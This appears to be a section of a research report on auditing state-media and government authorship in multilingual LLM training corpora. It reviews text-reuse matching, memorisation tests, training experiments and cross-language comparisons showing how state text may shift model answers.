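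Blocking crawlers could matter more in a small language because a few broadcasters supply so much of the text. If every state-media outlet labeled "independent" in the Hausa data blocked crawlers and the corpus lost all their pages, the state-media share of Hausa would fall from 7.0% to about 0.2%, all of it from controlled outlets. Blocking by independent outlets would not reduce the Uyghur state-media total, because none of it is labeled "independent".

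### Sites that republish state text

An audit based on a list of official sites misses state text that other publishers reprint. The Russian news agency TASS, for example, claims partnerships with 200 outlets in 114 countries, according to ISW's *The Kremlin's Expanding Media Conglomerate* (2026). ISW traces these partnerships to a Kremlin campaign, begun around 2015, to partner with local media as well as distribute its own channels more widely. The number of partners doesn't show how much TASS text they reprint.

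A government's supporters can also set up new sites to spread its content. In April 2025 DFRLab, a research group that studies disinformation, introduced a dashboard to track the Pravda network, a group of Russian sites that spreads content despite sanctions against it. A list like State Media Monitor's is poorly suited to finding such a network, because it names established media organisations and the network can add domains at any time.

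The shares in WorldStateMedia are therefore closer to a minimum for text that originates with state media. The Chinese figures give an idea of the possible gap. State outlets' own sites supply 0.2% of the Chinese pages in FineWeb-2, while CSMaP's *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* reports that 1.64% of Chinese documents in CulturaX match state-scripted news or articles from a Communist Party app. The corpora and methods differ, so the percentages are not directly comparable. An auditor who suspects republishing in another language can add a network's known domains to the list and count their pages separately, but finding copies on ordinary news sites requires comparing the texts themselves.

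## Tracing authorship when the website does not show it

Text-reuse matching traces documents by their wording instead of their web address. An auditor first gathers a reference collection of documents whose originator is known, then searches the corpus for pages that share long word sequences with them. This can find copies of a ministry's press release on a news site, a company blog or a spam page.

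Hannah Waight, Eddie Yang and colleagues used the method to look for Chinese government text in CulturaX. Their paper appeared in *Nature* in May 2026, and CSMaP, a research centre at New York University, summarises it on its site.

### How the matching works

The CSMaP team built its reference collection from two sources. The first was 530,694 articles that party and commercial newspapers published between 2012 and 2022. An earlier study had picked these out of about 10 million articles as probable copies of government scripts, which are texts that a central body such as the Communist Party's Publicity Department orders newspapers to print. The second was 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches "Xi Jinping Thought" and carries approved content. After removing duplicates, the team had about 622,000 articles.

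Chinese has no spaces between words, so a program first split each of the 189.5 million Chinese documents in CulturaX into words, as the companion page *How much Chinese state coordinated media appears in LLM training data?* explains. The team then broke each document into overlapping sequences of five words and compared these with the sequences in the reference articles. They used cosine similarity. If A and B are the sets of distinct sequences in two documents, and each sequence counts once however often it occurs, then

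cosine similarity = |A∩B| / √(|A| × |B|).

A document counted as a match if its highest score against any reference article was at least 0.2. Suppose an article has 200 distinct sequences, a web page has 800, and they share 100. The score is 100 / √(200 × 800) = 100 / 400, or 0.25, so the page matches. If the page had 2,000 sequences and still shared 100 with the article, the score would be only 0.16, and the page would not match.

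| Sequences in the article | Sequences on the page | Shared | Score | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 800 | 100 | 0.25 | yes |
| 200 | 2,000 | 100 | 0.16 | no |
| 200 | 2,000 | 200 (the whole article) | 0.32 | yes |
| 5,000 | 150 | 150 (the whole page) | 0.17 | no |

The page in the last row contains only an excerpt from a speech in the reference collection, but it doesn't match because the full speech is so much longer.

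If a page contains a share c of an article's sequences and has m times as many sequences as the article, the score is c / √m. A page with the complete article therefore matches until it is 25 times as long as the article, while a page with half the article matches only until it is 6.25 times as long. An auditor could catch more partial copies by cutting long documents into passages before comparing them, but would then have to choose and test a new cut-off.

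Deduplication doesn't work for this. The two documents in the first row of the table score only 100 / 900, or 0.11, on the similarity measure it uses, far below CulturaX's cut-off of 0.8.

### How the team tested the cut-off

Two documents can share a few sequences by chance, especially in a language full of set political phrases. To find out how similar two texts must be before chance is an unlikely explanation, two research assistants read pairs of CulturaX documents and scripted articles, sampled at random from several bands of similarity. They judged whether independent writers could have produced the overlap, or whether it showed that one text had copied from the other or both had copied from a third.

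One assistant saw copying in 85.6% of the pairs that scored between 0.2 and 0.3, and the other saw it in 94.8%. Both figures rose in the higher bands. Up to about one in seven matches just above the cut-off may therefore be false, and a smaller share of those with higher scores. The two assistants agreed on 88.2% of all pairs, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.66.

The test covered the newspaper scripts but not the app's articles, and it didn't estimate how much copied text scores below 0.2.

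The assistants also judged whether the two documents in a pair had the same main subject. In every band, the most common answer was that at least one document had no single subject, usually because the web page carried several unrelated items. Most matched pages therefore contain passages of state text rather than whole reprinted articles. An auditor who counts words should credit only the shared passages to the state, because crediting the full page would exaggerate the state's share.

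### State text on ordinary websites

About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text in CulturaX. The rate was much higher for documents that mention political leaders and institutions, ranging from 3.28% to 23.98% depending on the keyword. It was highest for plenums, the full meetings of the Party's Central Committee. Documents about football or the weather matched at about the overall rate.

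The overall figure is therefore a poor guide to what a model could have learned about Chinese politics. The 24% is the share of text about Party plenums that repeats official wording, so it is the relevant figure for that topic. Similarly, measuring who supplies the news requires using only news text as the denominator.

The team then searched the matched documents' addresses for gov.cn, the ending of Chinese government sites, and for the domains of 3,383 Chinese news websites. Only 12.2% of the matched documents were on these sites, though this was higher than the 7.64% for all the Chinese documents. If the overall match rate holds for the documents with usable addresses, about 2.6% of the pages on known government and news sites matched, compared with 1.6% of the pages elsewhere. The kind of site is therefore a weak clue to whether a page contains state text.

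The domain with the most matches, 71.cn, belongs to the Party's Beijing committee, and the next two belong to the state news agency Xinhua and the central government. But the top ten also include the websites of a biotechnology company, a machine manufacturer and a service for reading fiction, which an audit based on web addresses would classify as commercial. The top ten domains hold only about 21,000 matched documents, roughly 1% of the total, so labelling the largest publishers by hand would find very little of this text.

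An audit that checks only web addresses can miss about half of the documents that have a government publisher or contain state text. Government and court websites supply 1.65% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX. Almost the same share contain matched state text, but these are mostly different documents, because at most 12.2% of the matches can be on government sites. Together, the two groups make up a little over 3% of the Chinese documents.

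These comparisons are rough. The list of news sites is probably incomplete, which would make the 12.2% too low. About a quarter of CulturaX's Chinese documents came from OSCAR 2019 and OSCAR 21.09, and their web addresses are all missing or faulty. The team left these documents out when counting by domain but could include them when comparing texts.

Wikipedia shows a similar gap between publisher and originator. Only 0.04% of the Chinese documents have a Wikipedia address, but 0.13% passed the same cut-off when the team matched the text of 745,640 Wikipedia articles against CulturaX. Some of these pages may be copies that survived deduplication when the original didn't. Others may be sources that Wikipedia's editors copied.

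### What a match leaves open

A text-reuse audit can only find text that resembles its reference collection. As a check, the CSMaP team repeated the comparison with 7.2 million Xinhua articles and about 90,000 transcripts of the evening news on state television, and the match rates were consistently higher. The 1.64% therefore measures one well-defined kind of state text, the scripts and the app's articles, and understates how much text the state writes or shapes. The reference collection can also contain errors, because the earlier study predicted which newspaper articles followed a script and did not have the government's orders for each one.

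Cosine similarity also doesn't show who copied whom. It is the same in both directions, so a high score could mean that a website copied a newspaper, that the newspaper copied the website, or that both quoted a law. Publication dates could help, but the date in a crawl only shows when the crawler visited.

In China, standard official phrases also spread without anyone copying a particular article. A company might use them in a report on a meeting because readers expect that style. The team thinks this is probably more common than reprinting scripts. In such a case, the state originated the phrases, but a company employee wrote the page.

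Paraphrase easily defeats the method. If an editor replaces every fifth word of an article, 80% of the words stay the same, but every five-word sequence contains a changed word, so the score falls to zero. Translation has the same effect because a Uyghur version of a Chinese script would share no sequences with the original. An auditor would need the official Uyghur text to find copies of it.

### Languages without a reference collection

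The Chinese study could build on an earlier project that had already searched millions of newspaper articles for scripts. Most languages have nothing comparable, so an auditor who finds no copied state text in one of them should report the share as unmeasured, not as zero.

To find state media text on sites that don't identify its source, an auditor could search another corpus, such as HPLT 3.0, for copies of the pages that Li and colleagues released in 114 languages. FineWeb-2 is less suitable because its builders already removed near-copies. The search would miss reprints from any broadcaster whose site is not on the list of outlets used to build the collection. A match might also only mean that two newsrooms bought the same story from a news agency.

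Religious text is easier to trace because Bible translations have fixed wording and known translators, and collections such as the eBible Corpus already exist. An auditor could search for passages from such a collection to find scripture on sites outside the FineWeb-2 team's list of 39 Bible-related domains. The search would also separate the scripture on a church's website from its magazines and notices.

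If there is no reference collection, the auditor can search the corpus for long passages that appear on many domains. A speaker of the language can then try to trace the most widespread ones to a source. The search has to be done before deduplication. In FineWeb-2, the recorded sizes of duplicate clusters can point to copied documents, although a page that several crawls saved also produces a large cluster. This method can't find a government text that appears only once.

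The cut-off of 0.2 also needs a new test in each language. In Turkish or Uyghur, one long word with several endings can express what takes several words in Chinese, so two independent writers are less likely to produce the same five words in a row. But a small grammatical change to copied text also breaks more of the matching sequences. Two speakers of the language could read a few hundred pairs, as the assistants did for Chinese, and the auditor could set the cut-off where most pairs look copied.

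### Asking a model to complete a phrase

Text-reuse matching requires access to the corpus, which the developers of most commercial models don't provide. An auditor can instead test whether a model has memorised a text by entering the beginning of a distinctive phrase and checking whether the model continues it in the original words. If the rest of the phrase is hard to guess, a correct continuation suggests that the phrase was in the training data.

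Models memorise only a small part of their training text. The CSMaP paper cites an estimate of 1% for GPT-J, an older open model, and notes that the rate rises with model size and with how often a text is repeated. Most random passages would therefore fail the test even if they were in the training data. The team instead used lasso regression, a statistical method that keeps only the most predictive features, to find 1,000 phrases of 20 words that were typical of the state collection.

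They gave each model the first ten words of a phrase and compared its answer with the real ending by edit distance. This is the number of characters that must be added, deleted or replaced to turn one text into the other, divided by the length of the longer text. A phrase counted as memorised if the distance was below 0.4. If the longer text has 20 characters, that allows up to seven changes.

The five models were OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Instruct, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. They completed between 3% and almost 10% of the state phrases, excluding those a model refused to continue. About half of these completions still counted under a stricter limit of 0.2. The rates were lower for 30-word phrases.

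The percentages don't measure how much of the training data is state text. The team chose phrases that a model would be especially likely to memorise, so state text could make up much less than 10% of the corpus even when the rate is 10%. A low rate also doesn't show that state text is absent.

### Comparison phrases

A model might also complete a phrase because the ending is obvious. The team therefore ran the same test on about 1,000 typical phrases from CulturaX documents that had little or no overlap with the state collection. The models completed the state phrases at least as often as the typical ones.

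Many of the comparison phrases seem to be boilerplate, such as the notice that an article represents only its author's views. Such notices are easy to complete, which makes them a demanding comparison. To check this, the team measured how many ways each ten-word opening continues in a sample of 9.5 million CulturaX documents. They used Shannon entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of the opening's occurrences that have the i-th ending. H is zero if the opening always continues in the same way, and it rises as the endings become more varied. It was zero for 44% of the comparison openings but only 6.5% of the state openings, and the median was 0.002 for the first group and 0.84 for the second. The state phrases were therefore harder to guess, at least from what usually follows them in CulturaX.

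The team thinks the models memorised the state phrases because their training data repeated them more often. The CulturaX sample doesn't support this, because the typical state opening occurred 89 times in it and the typical comparison opening 3,469 times. The explanation could still be right if the developers trained on a different mix, for example because they filtered out more of the legal notices.

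An auditor could help separate memory from guessing by also testing the model on official phrases from documents published after its training ended. The model can't have memorised these documents, so its success rate would show how often it can guess official language from the style alone.

### What a completed phrase proves

Models can also reproduce text that was deleted from their data before training. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch and collected 50-token sequences that the models could complete exactly from the first 25 tokens. They then deleted these sequences from the training data and trained new models, which still completed about 40% of the sequences. When they also deleted passages that only partly overlapped with the sequences, the figure fell to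 about 1%.

Some of the deleted sequences had near-copies or shorter fragments elsewhere in the data, while others followed a simple pattern, such as counting. Near-copies are a minor problem for an authorship audit, since a lightly edited reprint of a government script still contains the government's words. Predictable patterns are more serious because a model could answer correctly without any state text in the corpus.

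*Hubble* (2025) points out that an outside observer usually can't tell whether a finished model memorised a sentence because it was simple or because it was repeated. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated Liu and colleagues' experiment on a small open model and found that many of the memorised texts were software licences and other boilerplate.

The phrases in the Chinese test have a related weakness. Several are slogans, such as a line calling on people to strengthen the "Four Consciousnesses". A model could have learned this from a newspaper, a school essay or an article criticising it. Completing the slogan suggests that the training data contained the wording, but doesn't identify the publisher. It also doesn't show whether the model will favour the government in its answers, which the paper's later studies examine.

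To look for evidence that the models had been trained on whole state articles, the CSMaP team also tested longer passages. They took 6,499 scripted articles that at least 30 newspapers had printed on the same day, chose three consecutive sentences at random from each, and gave the models the first half of each passage. The five models produced 50 near-copies of the second half, covering 37 different passages. Claude 3 Opus produced 26 of the 50, a near-copy for about 0.4% of the articles.

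Some of these results are more convincing than others. Three models correctly continued a May 2015 report on an interest rate cut, including both new rates, which is hard without training on the announcement or a close copy. But several of the 50 are messages of condolence from President Xi, after a plane fire in Moscow and the explosion in Beirut. The Moscow and Beirut messages end in almost the same words, so a model that had memorised one could complete the other.

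### The rerun on newer models

The five models in the paper were old by the time it appeared, so Solomon Messing, one of its authors, built a companion site that repeats the test on ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and three Chinese models. *Memorization Evidence* reports that the newer and larger models complete more of the phrases, and that models still complete state phrases more often than general web text. According to CSMaP's companion site, Messing accepted a job at Google DeepMind after *Nature* had accepted the paper.

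Part of the increase could come from changes in the method. The original test compared only the start of each answer with the real ending. The rerun searched the whole answer for the best match, because newer models often add a comment before they continue the text. This change can only raise the rates. Messing also applied the new rule to the old answers, but those were limited to 64 tokens, while the newer models could write 256. Longer answers offer more places for a match.

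Unlike the older models, the newer ones were also given an explicit instruction to continue the text without comment. Comparing state and web phrases within one model is more reliable than comparing generations, because both sets of phrases were treated the same way. The trend can be checked by rescoring the answers with the original rule, which the published code still supports.

The same test could work in other languages, but it needs many phrases because completion rates are so low. If a model completes 30 of 1,000 phrases, the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 2.1% to 4.3%. If it completes 3 of 100, the interval is 1.0% to 8.5%, which is usually too wide to tell state phrases from ordinary ones. A language with only a few hundred official documents online may not have enough distinctive phrases that recur often enough for a model to memorise.

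## Testing whether skewed authorship changes what models say

To show that skewed authorship changes what models say, an audit needs separate evidence that the text is in the corpus, that training on it shifts a model's answers, and that the models people use show the same shift.

The CSMaP team's *Nature* paper on Chinese state text is the most complete attempt to link all three. Its first two studies found that CulturaX contains this text and that commercial models could complete its typical phrases. The other four studies examine what models say.

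### Training a model on government scripts

The team could not change the training data of a commercial model, and training several large models from scratch would have cost too much. They therefore further trained Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta, on Chinese text (continued pretraining). The model's original training data included very little Chinese, so it probably contained almost no Chinese state text.

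They trained three copies of the model, each on a different set of documents:

| Training set | Contents | Matched to the scripted articles by |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted news | newspaper articles that probably followed a government script | – |
| Other news | newspaper articles that probably did not | broad topic, year and length |
| Web text | random Chinese documents from CulturaX with little or no overlap with state text | length |

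Comparing the two sets of news comes close to a test of authorship. Both sets came from the same pool of 46 Chinese newspapers, so the publishers were similar, but a government body wrote the scripts and the newspapers produced the other articles. The match is not exact, because the topics were as broad as "local politics". The Chinese state also controls the newspapers, so the comparison is between more and less state influence.

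Each copy learned from 64,000 examples of up to 512 tokens, or at most 33 million tokens in total. The team saved a version after every 6,400 examples. They then taught every version to answer questions, using the same 6,706 instructions, mostly in English. As a baseline, they did the same with a copy of the original model that had no extra Chinese training.

Finally, they asked each version 144 questions in Chinese about China. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the baseline model's answer and picked the one more favourable to China. If the extra training had no effect, GPT-4o would pick the trained model's answer about half the time.

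After only 6,400 examples, the model trained on scripts gave the more favourable answer in almost 80% of comparisons. Training on the other two sets also made answers more favourable, but less so. Part of the shift therefore comes from Chinese text in general, and the scripts added to it.

When asked whether China is an autocracy, the baseline model and the model trained on web text answered yes. The model trained on other news answered no and described a hybrid system, while the model trained on scripts answered no and called China a democracy. The answers about local elections did not follow the same order. All four models described the elections as fair, at least to some extent, and the model trained on other news mentioned the most problems, including that candidates need government approval.

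The effect was strongest in the language of the training text. The scripts also made answers noticeably more favourable in traditional Chinese and Japanese, and somewhat more favourable in Korean. These languages share progressively fewer tokens with simplified Chinese. Answers about countries other than China changed much less. The team found similar results with a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B, and when GPT-4o rated each answer on its own instead of comparing two.

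A reviewer objected that commercial developers mix state text with neutral and critical text, whereas this experiment gave the model almost nothing but propaganda. The team replied that state wording makes up a large share of Chinese web text on some political subjects. They also pointed out that the scripts were not the last training material, because question-answering training followed them.

The objection still applies to the size of the effect. The team did not test a mixed corpus with a realistic share of scripts. The model was also trained on the scripts after all its other pretraining text, and text from late in training tends to have more influence. The published error margins cover variation between questions but not between training runs, so chance differences between runs could explain some of the gap between the sets. The experiment is good evidence that government scripts can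 shift a model's answers, but we can't tell from it how far they shifted ChatGPT or Claude.

### Asking the same question in Chinese and English

If commercial models learned from Chinese state text, they should describe China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The CSMaP team tested this with GPT-3.5, using 70 questions about China and 191 about other countries. They asked, for example, whether Xi Jinping is a dictator and whether the National People's Congress, China's legislature, is a "rubber stamp".

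They put each question to the model once in Chinese and once in English, then translated each answer into the other language. Nine research assistants saw both answers in the same language, without knowing which was the translation, and chose the more favourable one. The team had registered the design in advance, which makes it harder to pick questions or analyses that give the desired result.

For questions about China, the assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese 75.3% of the time. For the other questions, they chose it 52.8% of the time, close to chance.

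A Chinese answer could count toward the 75.3% without praising the government, if it was slightly less critical than the English one. The 52.8% covers varied results, because most assistants preferred the Chinese answer for some of those questions and the English answer for others.

The team then used language models as judges so that they could test more models, with 828 questions about six countries. For questions about China, the judges preferred the Chinese answer in most cases:

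| Model | Chinese answer judged more favourable to China |
|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 68.8% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 88.2% |

The more capable model from each company had the larger gap between languages. Two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend, and the models in each pair may differ in training data as well as size.

The judges showed no clear preference for Chinese answers about the United States or Britain. For Russia and North Korea, they preferred the Chinese answer in 53.5% to 77.8% of cases, depending on the model. This fits the idea that state media are involved, because Chinese state outlets also defend other authoritarian governments.

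### Questions from real users

Researchers' questions about dictators may not resemble what people ask chatbots, so the team repeated the test with 822 questions from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT's models. They added 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. All the questions mentioned Xi Jinping or the Communist Party. The models again gave more favourable answers in Chinese.

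The team estimated that only about 1.7% of the Chinese conversations in WildChat began with a request about Chinese politics. In a sample of 98 of these, 29 users wanted an answer to a question, while 46 asked the model to write something, often a school essay or a document for work. A slant in these texts could reach people who never used the chatbot, and texts posted online could end up in a later training corpus.

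WildChat's users volunteered their conversations, so they are not a random sample of Chinese speakers, and a few heavy users may account for many of the conversations. The test shows that the difference between languages also appears with real questions, but it doesn't measure how often a typical user would encounter it.

The models in these tests date from 2024 or earlier. When the paper appeared in 2026, the team reported replicating the language comparison on the newest models, and readers can explore the results on CSMaP's companion site. The difference between languages has therefore persisted across several generations of models, although its cause may not be the same in each.

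### Comparing 37 countries

The fourth test looked for the same pattern outside China. The CSMaP team chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their national language. In such countries, domestic media are more likely to supply much of the text about the country's politics in that language. Spanish would be unsuitable, for example, because its text comes from many countries.

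They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and the two Claude models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the national language. A language model then judged which answer was more favourable to the country. They compared the results with press freedom scores from Reporters Without Borders, which campaigns for journalists' rights.

The models tended to answer more favourably in the national language than in English where the press was less free. The six countries with the least free press were India, Pakistan, Tajikistan, Turkey, Turkmenistan and Vietnam. In the countries with the freest press, such as Norway and Estonia, answers in the national language were about as favourable as those in English or slightly less so. The team says this result also held up on newer models.

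The pattern was weaker for questions about political leaders, especially in the Claude models, which often avoided judging individuals. The choice of leaders may also have weakened it, since in most countries half of those chosen came from the opposition, and praise for them is not praise for the government.

The test is a correlation across 37 countries. The team did not measure who wrote the text in each language, and press freedom is only a rough substitute. India has one of the lowest scores, for example, but according to Li and colleagues, its state media are mainly radio and television and have little presence on the web. If answers in Hindi are more favourable to India, text written by state media may not be the main reason.

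With the WorldStateMedia dataset, a researcher could run a better test by replacing the press freedom score with the share of each language's pages that comes from controlled state media. In FineWeb-2, this share is about 3.6% for Kazakh and zero for Norwegian Nynorsk. If it predicted the models' answers better than press freedom does, that would strengthen the case that authorship affects those answers. If press freedom remained the better predictor, censorship or fear among private writers might matter more than the amount of state text.

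The CSMaP team also tested a subject outside politics by asking three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age children should receive each vaccine. The models most often gave the American schedule, whatever the language. The team therefore looked at the 487 doses for which a country's official advice differed from the American schedule. GPT-4o gave the country's own timing about 8% of the time when the country had 60% of the language's speakers, and almost 17% when it had 98%.

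This suggests that health ministries, too, can influence what a model says in their language. But that influence is limited, since even in the most favourable cases GPT-4o missed the national advice more than four times out of five.

### Rival explanations

State text is not the only possible reason why a model answers differently in two languages. The paper includes checks on most of the alternatives:

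| Rival explanation | Main check |
|---|---|
| People write more warmly about their own country in their own language | other Chinese text in the training experiment; countries with a free press |
| Lessons in answering questions differ between languages | identical lessons for all versions in the training experiment |
| The developer built in a political view | comparison of each model with itself in two languages |
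| Translation changes the tone of answers | judging each pair in both languages; questions about other countries |
| Language models are unreliable judges | human raters; a statistical correction |
| English text is unusually critical of some countries | Spanish and Chinese in place of English |

Ordinary national pride doesn't explain all of the results. If it did, answers in Norwegian or Danish should also be more favourable to those countries than answers in English, but generally they were not. Pride also can't explain why scripts shifted Llama's answers more than other Chinese text did.

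However, where the state punishes critics, private authors may praise it or avoid politics, and their pages will also make a model more favourable to the state. This effect would come from state power rather than state authorship, so an audit of publishers or copied text would miss it.

**Instruction tuning.** *How Susceptible Are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) found that tuning a model on even small amounts of slanted instruction data shifted its political positions, including on topics that the data did not cover.

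In the training experiment, every version of Llama was tuned on the same instructions, so the tuning can't explain the differences between them. But when the CSMaP team translated the instructions into Chinese, the scripts had a smaller effect. Tuning in a language can therefore weaken what a model learned from pretraining text in that language.

Uneven tuning across languages remains a plausible alternative explanation for commercial models. If a developer's English tuning makes a model more critical of authoritarian governments and only part of this carries over to Chinese, the model could be less critical of them in Chinese even if its Chinese pretraining text had no slant. Only the companies know how much tuning they did in each language. A lack of tuning can't fully explain the country comparison, though, because Estonian and Icelandic are also small languages and their countries did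 not show the pattern seen for Turkmenistan and Tajikistan.

**Developers' choices.** Comparing a model's answers across languages holds the developer constant, so it doesn't measure the developer's influence. The team also compared GPT-4o with DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and found DeepSeek's answer more favourable to China for 99% of the questions, in both languages. This gap between developers was larger than the gap between languages in any of the four American models.

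*Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that American models leaned towards the United States and Chinese models towards China. These differences could come from the choice of training text, from tuning or from rules that Chinese companies must follow.

Translated text might sound more neutral than an original, which could sway a judge, so the team had each pair judged in both languages. When the judge reads in English, only the Chinese answer is a translation, and when the judge reads in Chinese, only the English answer is. A constant preference for originals would therefore favour each answer once and cancel out.

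The design can't remove differences between the Chinese and English questions. The Chinese word for "autocracy" may have a different tone from the English one and so prompt a different answer. The questions about other countries help address this, because they used the same words and their results showed no overall preference for the Chinese answers.

**Language models as judges.** Humans judged only the first comparison, with GPT-3.5. For the larger comparison between Chinese and English, the team checked the language models' judgments against labels from three research assistants. The team also corrected for the models' errors, which barely changed the results.

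The study did not report the same correction for the 37 countries. Using GPT-4o instead of Claude Opus to judge Claude's answers gave similar results, but two models can make the same mistake. The pattern was also somewhat weaker for the Claude models when the judge read the answers in the national language instead of English. Speakers of Turkmen, Tajik and a few other languages could check a sample by hand.

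A gap between answers in English and another language could arise because the English answers are harsh, rather than because the other answers are favourable. When the team used Spanish or Chinese as the comparison language instead of English, the pattern across countries stayed much the same, except for Claude Sonnet with Chinese.

No single alternative explanation easily accounts for all four tests, which is the main argument for the team's interpretation. But that interpretation is an inference to the best explanation, because nobody has removed state text from a commercial model's training data and measured the result. In *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, a summary for general readers, Waight, Yang and colleagues describe their research as explaining "part of why" answers differ between languages, which is a fair description of the evidence.

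### State media in retrieval

Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search for documents before they answer and add what they find to the prompt. Li and colleagues used their WorldStateMedia dataset to test how state media affect these systems. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, using 720 questions in the languages of the countries concerned and in English.

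The researchers varied the language and the national origin of the articles the system searched. The system searched either a country's English articles, which mainly address foreigners, or its articles in other languages, which mainly address its own citizens. The articles came either from the media of one country, chosen by the language of the question, or from the pooled media of every country that claims the territory. For a question in Russian about Crimea, a one-country search would cover only Russian outlets, while a pooled search would cover both Russian and Ukrainian outlets.

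Researchers measured how often a model's English answers about disputed territories agreed with Wikipedia and how often the model gave the same answer in different languages. They also calculated a bias score, which compares how often the model agreed with Wikipedia when answering in the language of the country that controls the territory and when answering in the other claimants' languages.

Searching one country's media in English produced the most divided answers. The bias score rose above 100% for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R, so agreement with Wikipedia was at least twice as high in one group of languages as in the other. English articles for foreign readers may be more one-sided, or claims in English may influence the models' answers more. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

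Pooling the media of all claimants made every model's answers more consistent across languages, but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. Across 16 combinations of model and search method, searching state media reduced that agreement in 8, left it unchanged in 6 and raised it in 2. Searching Wikipedia raised it in 7 of 8 combinations. This comparison favours Wikipedia, because Wikipedia also supplied the correct answers.

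Media pooled from several countries may not be balanced. In a separate comparison of controlled Russian and Ukrainian media, Li and colleagues had 215,984 English articles from Russia and 4,066 from Ukraine. If a search returns only the closest matches, the country with 50 times as many articles could easily supply most of them. The two sides also describe the same events in different words. For example, Crimea "rejoined" Russia in one article, but Russia "annexed" it in another.

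These results come from retrieval, so they are not evidence about pretraining. There, the model reads a few state articles just before it answers, and they may be the only evidence in its prompt. In pretraining, the same articles are a tiny part of a huge mixture, and whatever the model learns from them is stored in its weights. Deleting them from the corpus therefore doesn't change a model already trained on it, whereas removing them from a prompt eliminates their effect.

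Li and colleagues suggest that searching a single country's media approximates searching in a language in which one state supplies most of the text. The comparison is useful for thinking about search systems in such a language, but a model that follows an article in its prompt might not have changed its answer if it had seen the same article only in training. The four models were also old by 2026, and the researchers leave testing newer ones to later work.

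### Moral and cultural answers

Politics is a likely place to find state influence, because governments try hard to control what people write about it. Moral and cultural questions are a broader test. Several recent studies examined whether models' values vary with the language of the prompt.

*Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI* (Lu, Song and Zhang, 2025) compared answers in Chinese and English from OpenAI's GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. In Chinese, both models emphasized relationships more and the individual less. They also reasoned more holistically, paying more attention to context. These differences match those psychologists have reported between people in China and the United States.

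In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2026), Buyl and colleagues asked models to describe politically important people in the six official languages of the United Nations, then measured the moral judgements in the descriptions. The judgements varied with the language, but also between models from different regions and from different American companies, so language is only one of several influences.

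Bulté and Terryn found that language had less effect in *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2026). They asked ten models 63 survey questions about values, in 11 languages, with and without an instruction to answer from the perspective of a particular country. Changing the language changed the answers, but the models remained closest to the values of a few countries, mainly the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Naming a country brought the answers closer to those of its people than switching to its language did, and doing both worked no better than naming the country in English.

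If models simply took on the values of whoever wrote a language's text, switching languages should have had a larger effect. One possible reason it didn't is that tuning pushes models towards similar answers in every language. Another is that models share much of what they learn across languages, so English text influences their answers in all of them.

These three studies compare what models say, but none traces the differences to a measured mix of publishers. A difference in values between Chinese and English answers could come from newspapers, novels, forums or tuning.

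In *On the Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) tested how well models handle names, foods and other items from Arab and Western cultures, and related the results to how often the items appeared in pretraining text. The gap in performance between Arab and Western items was larger in Arabic than in English. In Arabic, models had particular trouble with frequent words that have several meanings, such as people's names that are also everyday words.

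This study connects a model's behaviour to word frequency in its corpus rather than to authorship. It also suggests that a cultural bias found in a language may come from how the language is written or how the tokenizer splits its words, in which case changing the publishers might not fix it.

For text from other institutions, such as religious bodies, there is even less evidence.

### An experiment that would isolate authorship

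The missing experiment would train copies of one model on text that matches in language, topic and quantity but comes from different institutions. Feng and colleagues ran a similar experiment in English for *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023). They trained models further on left-leaning and right-leaning text and found that the models' political positions moved accordingly, but they grouped the text by political leaning rather than by kind of institution.

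Arabic would be a good language for the test because it has plenty of text from both kinds of state media. Of the Arabic state-media pages in FineWeb-2, 83.3% come from controlled outlets and 9.0% from independent ones, while the rest have no grade. Even the independent outlets have hundreds of thousands of pages, and the Chinese experiment needed only about 41,500 articles for each of its two sets of news. A researcher could train four versions:

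| Version | Test text | Rest of the training text |
|---|---|---|
| A | controlled state media | ordinary Arabic web pages |
| B | independent public broadcasters | the same pages |
| C | private newspapers | the same pages |
| D | more ordinary web pages | the same pages |

The researcher would match the articles in A, B and C by topic, date and length, and use the same number of tokens from each. Topics should be narrow, such as a particular election or a change in fuel prices. The researcher should not match articles by tone or opinion, because an institution probably influences a model through these, and matching them would remove the effect the experiment is meant to find.

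Each category should include several publishers from different countries. Otherwise a difference between A and B might only reflect one newspaper's style, or differences between Egyptian and Gulf usage. Removing the outlets' names from the articles would also help, since the model may already associate some outlets with certain views.

The share of test text should vary between sets of runs. One set could use 4%, close to the 4.4% of Arabic pages in FineWeb-2 that come from controlled state media. Another could use 20%, to represent subjects on which state text is much more common. This would answer the objection that the Chinese experiment used almost nothing but propaganda. The researcher should spread the test text evenly through the training data, so that no version of the model is trained on it only at the end.

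Training each version several times, with the documents in a different random order each time, would show how much results vary by chance. All versions would then receive the same instruction tuning, once in English and once in Arabic, because in the Chinese experiment, the language of the instructions made a difference.

The questions should cover politics, values and plain facts, in both Arabic and English. With 144 questions, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, so several hundred would be better. Arabic speakers who don't know which version of the model produced an answer should judge at least a sample of the answers.

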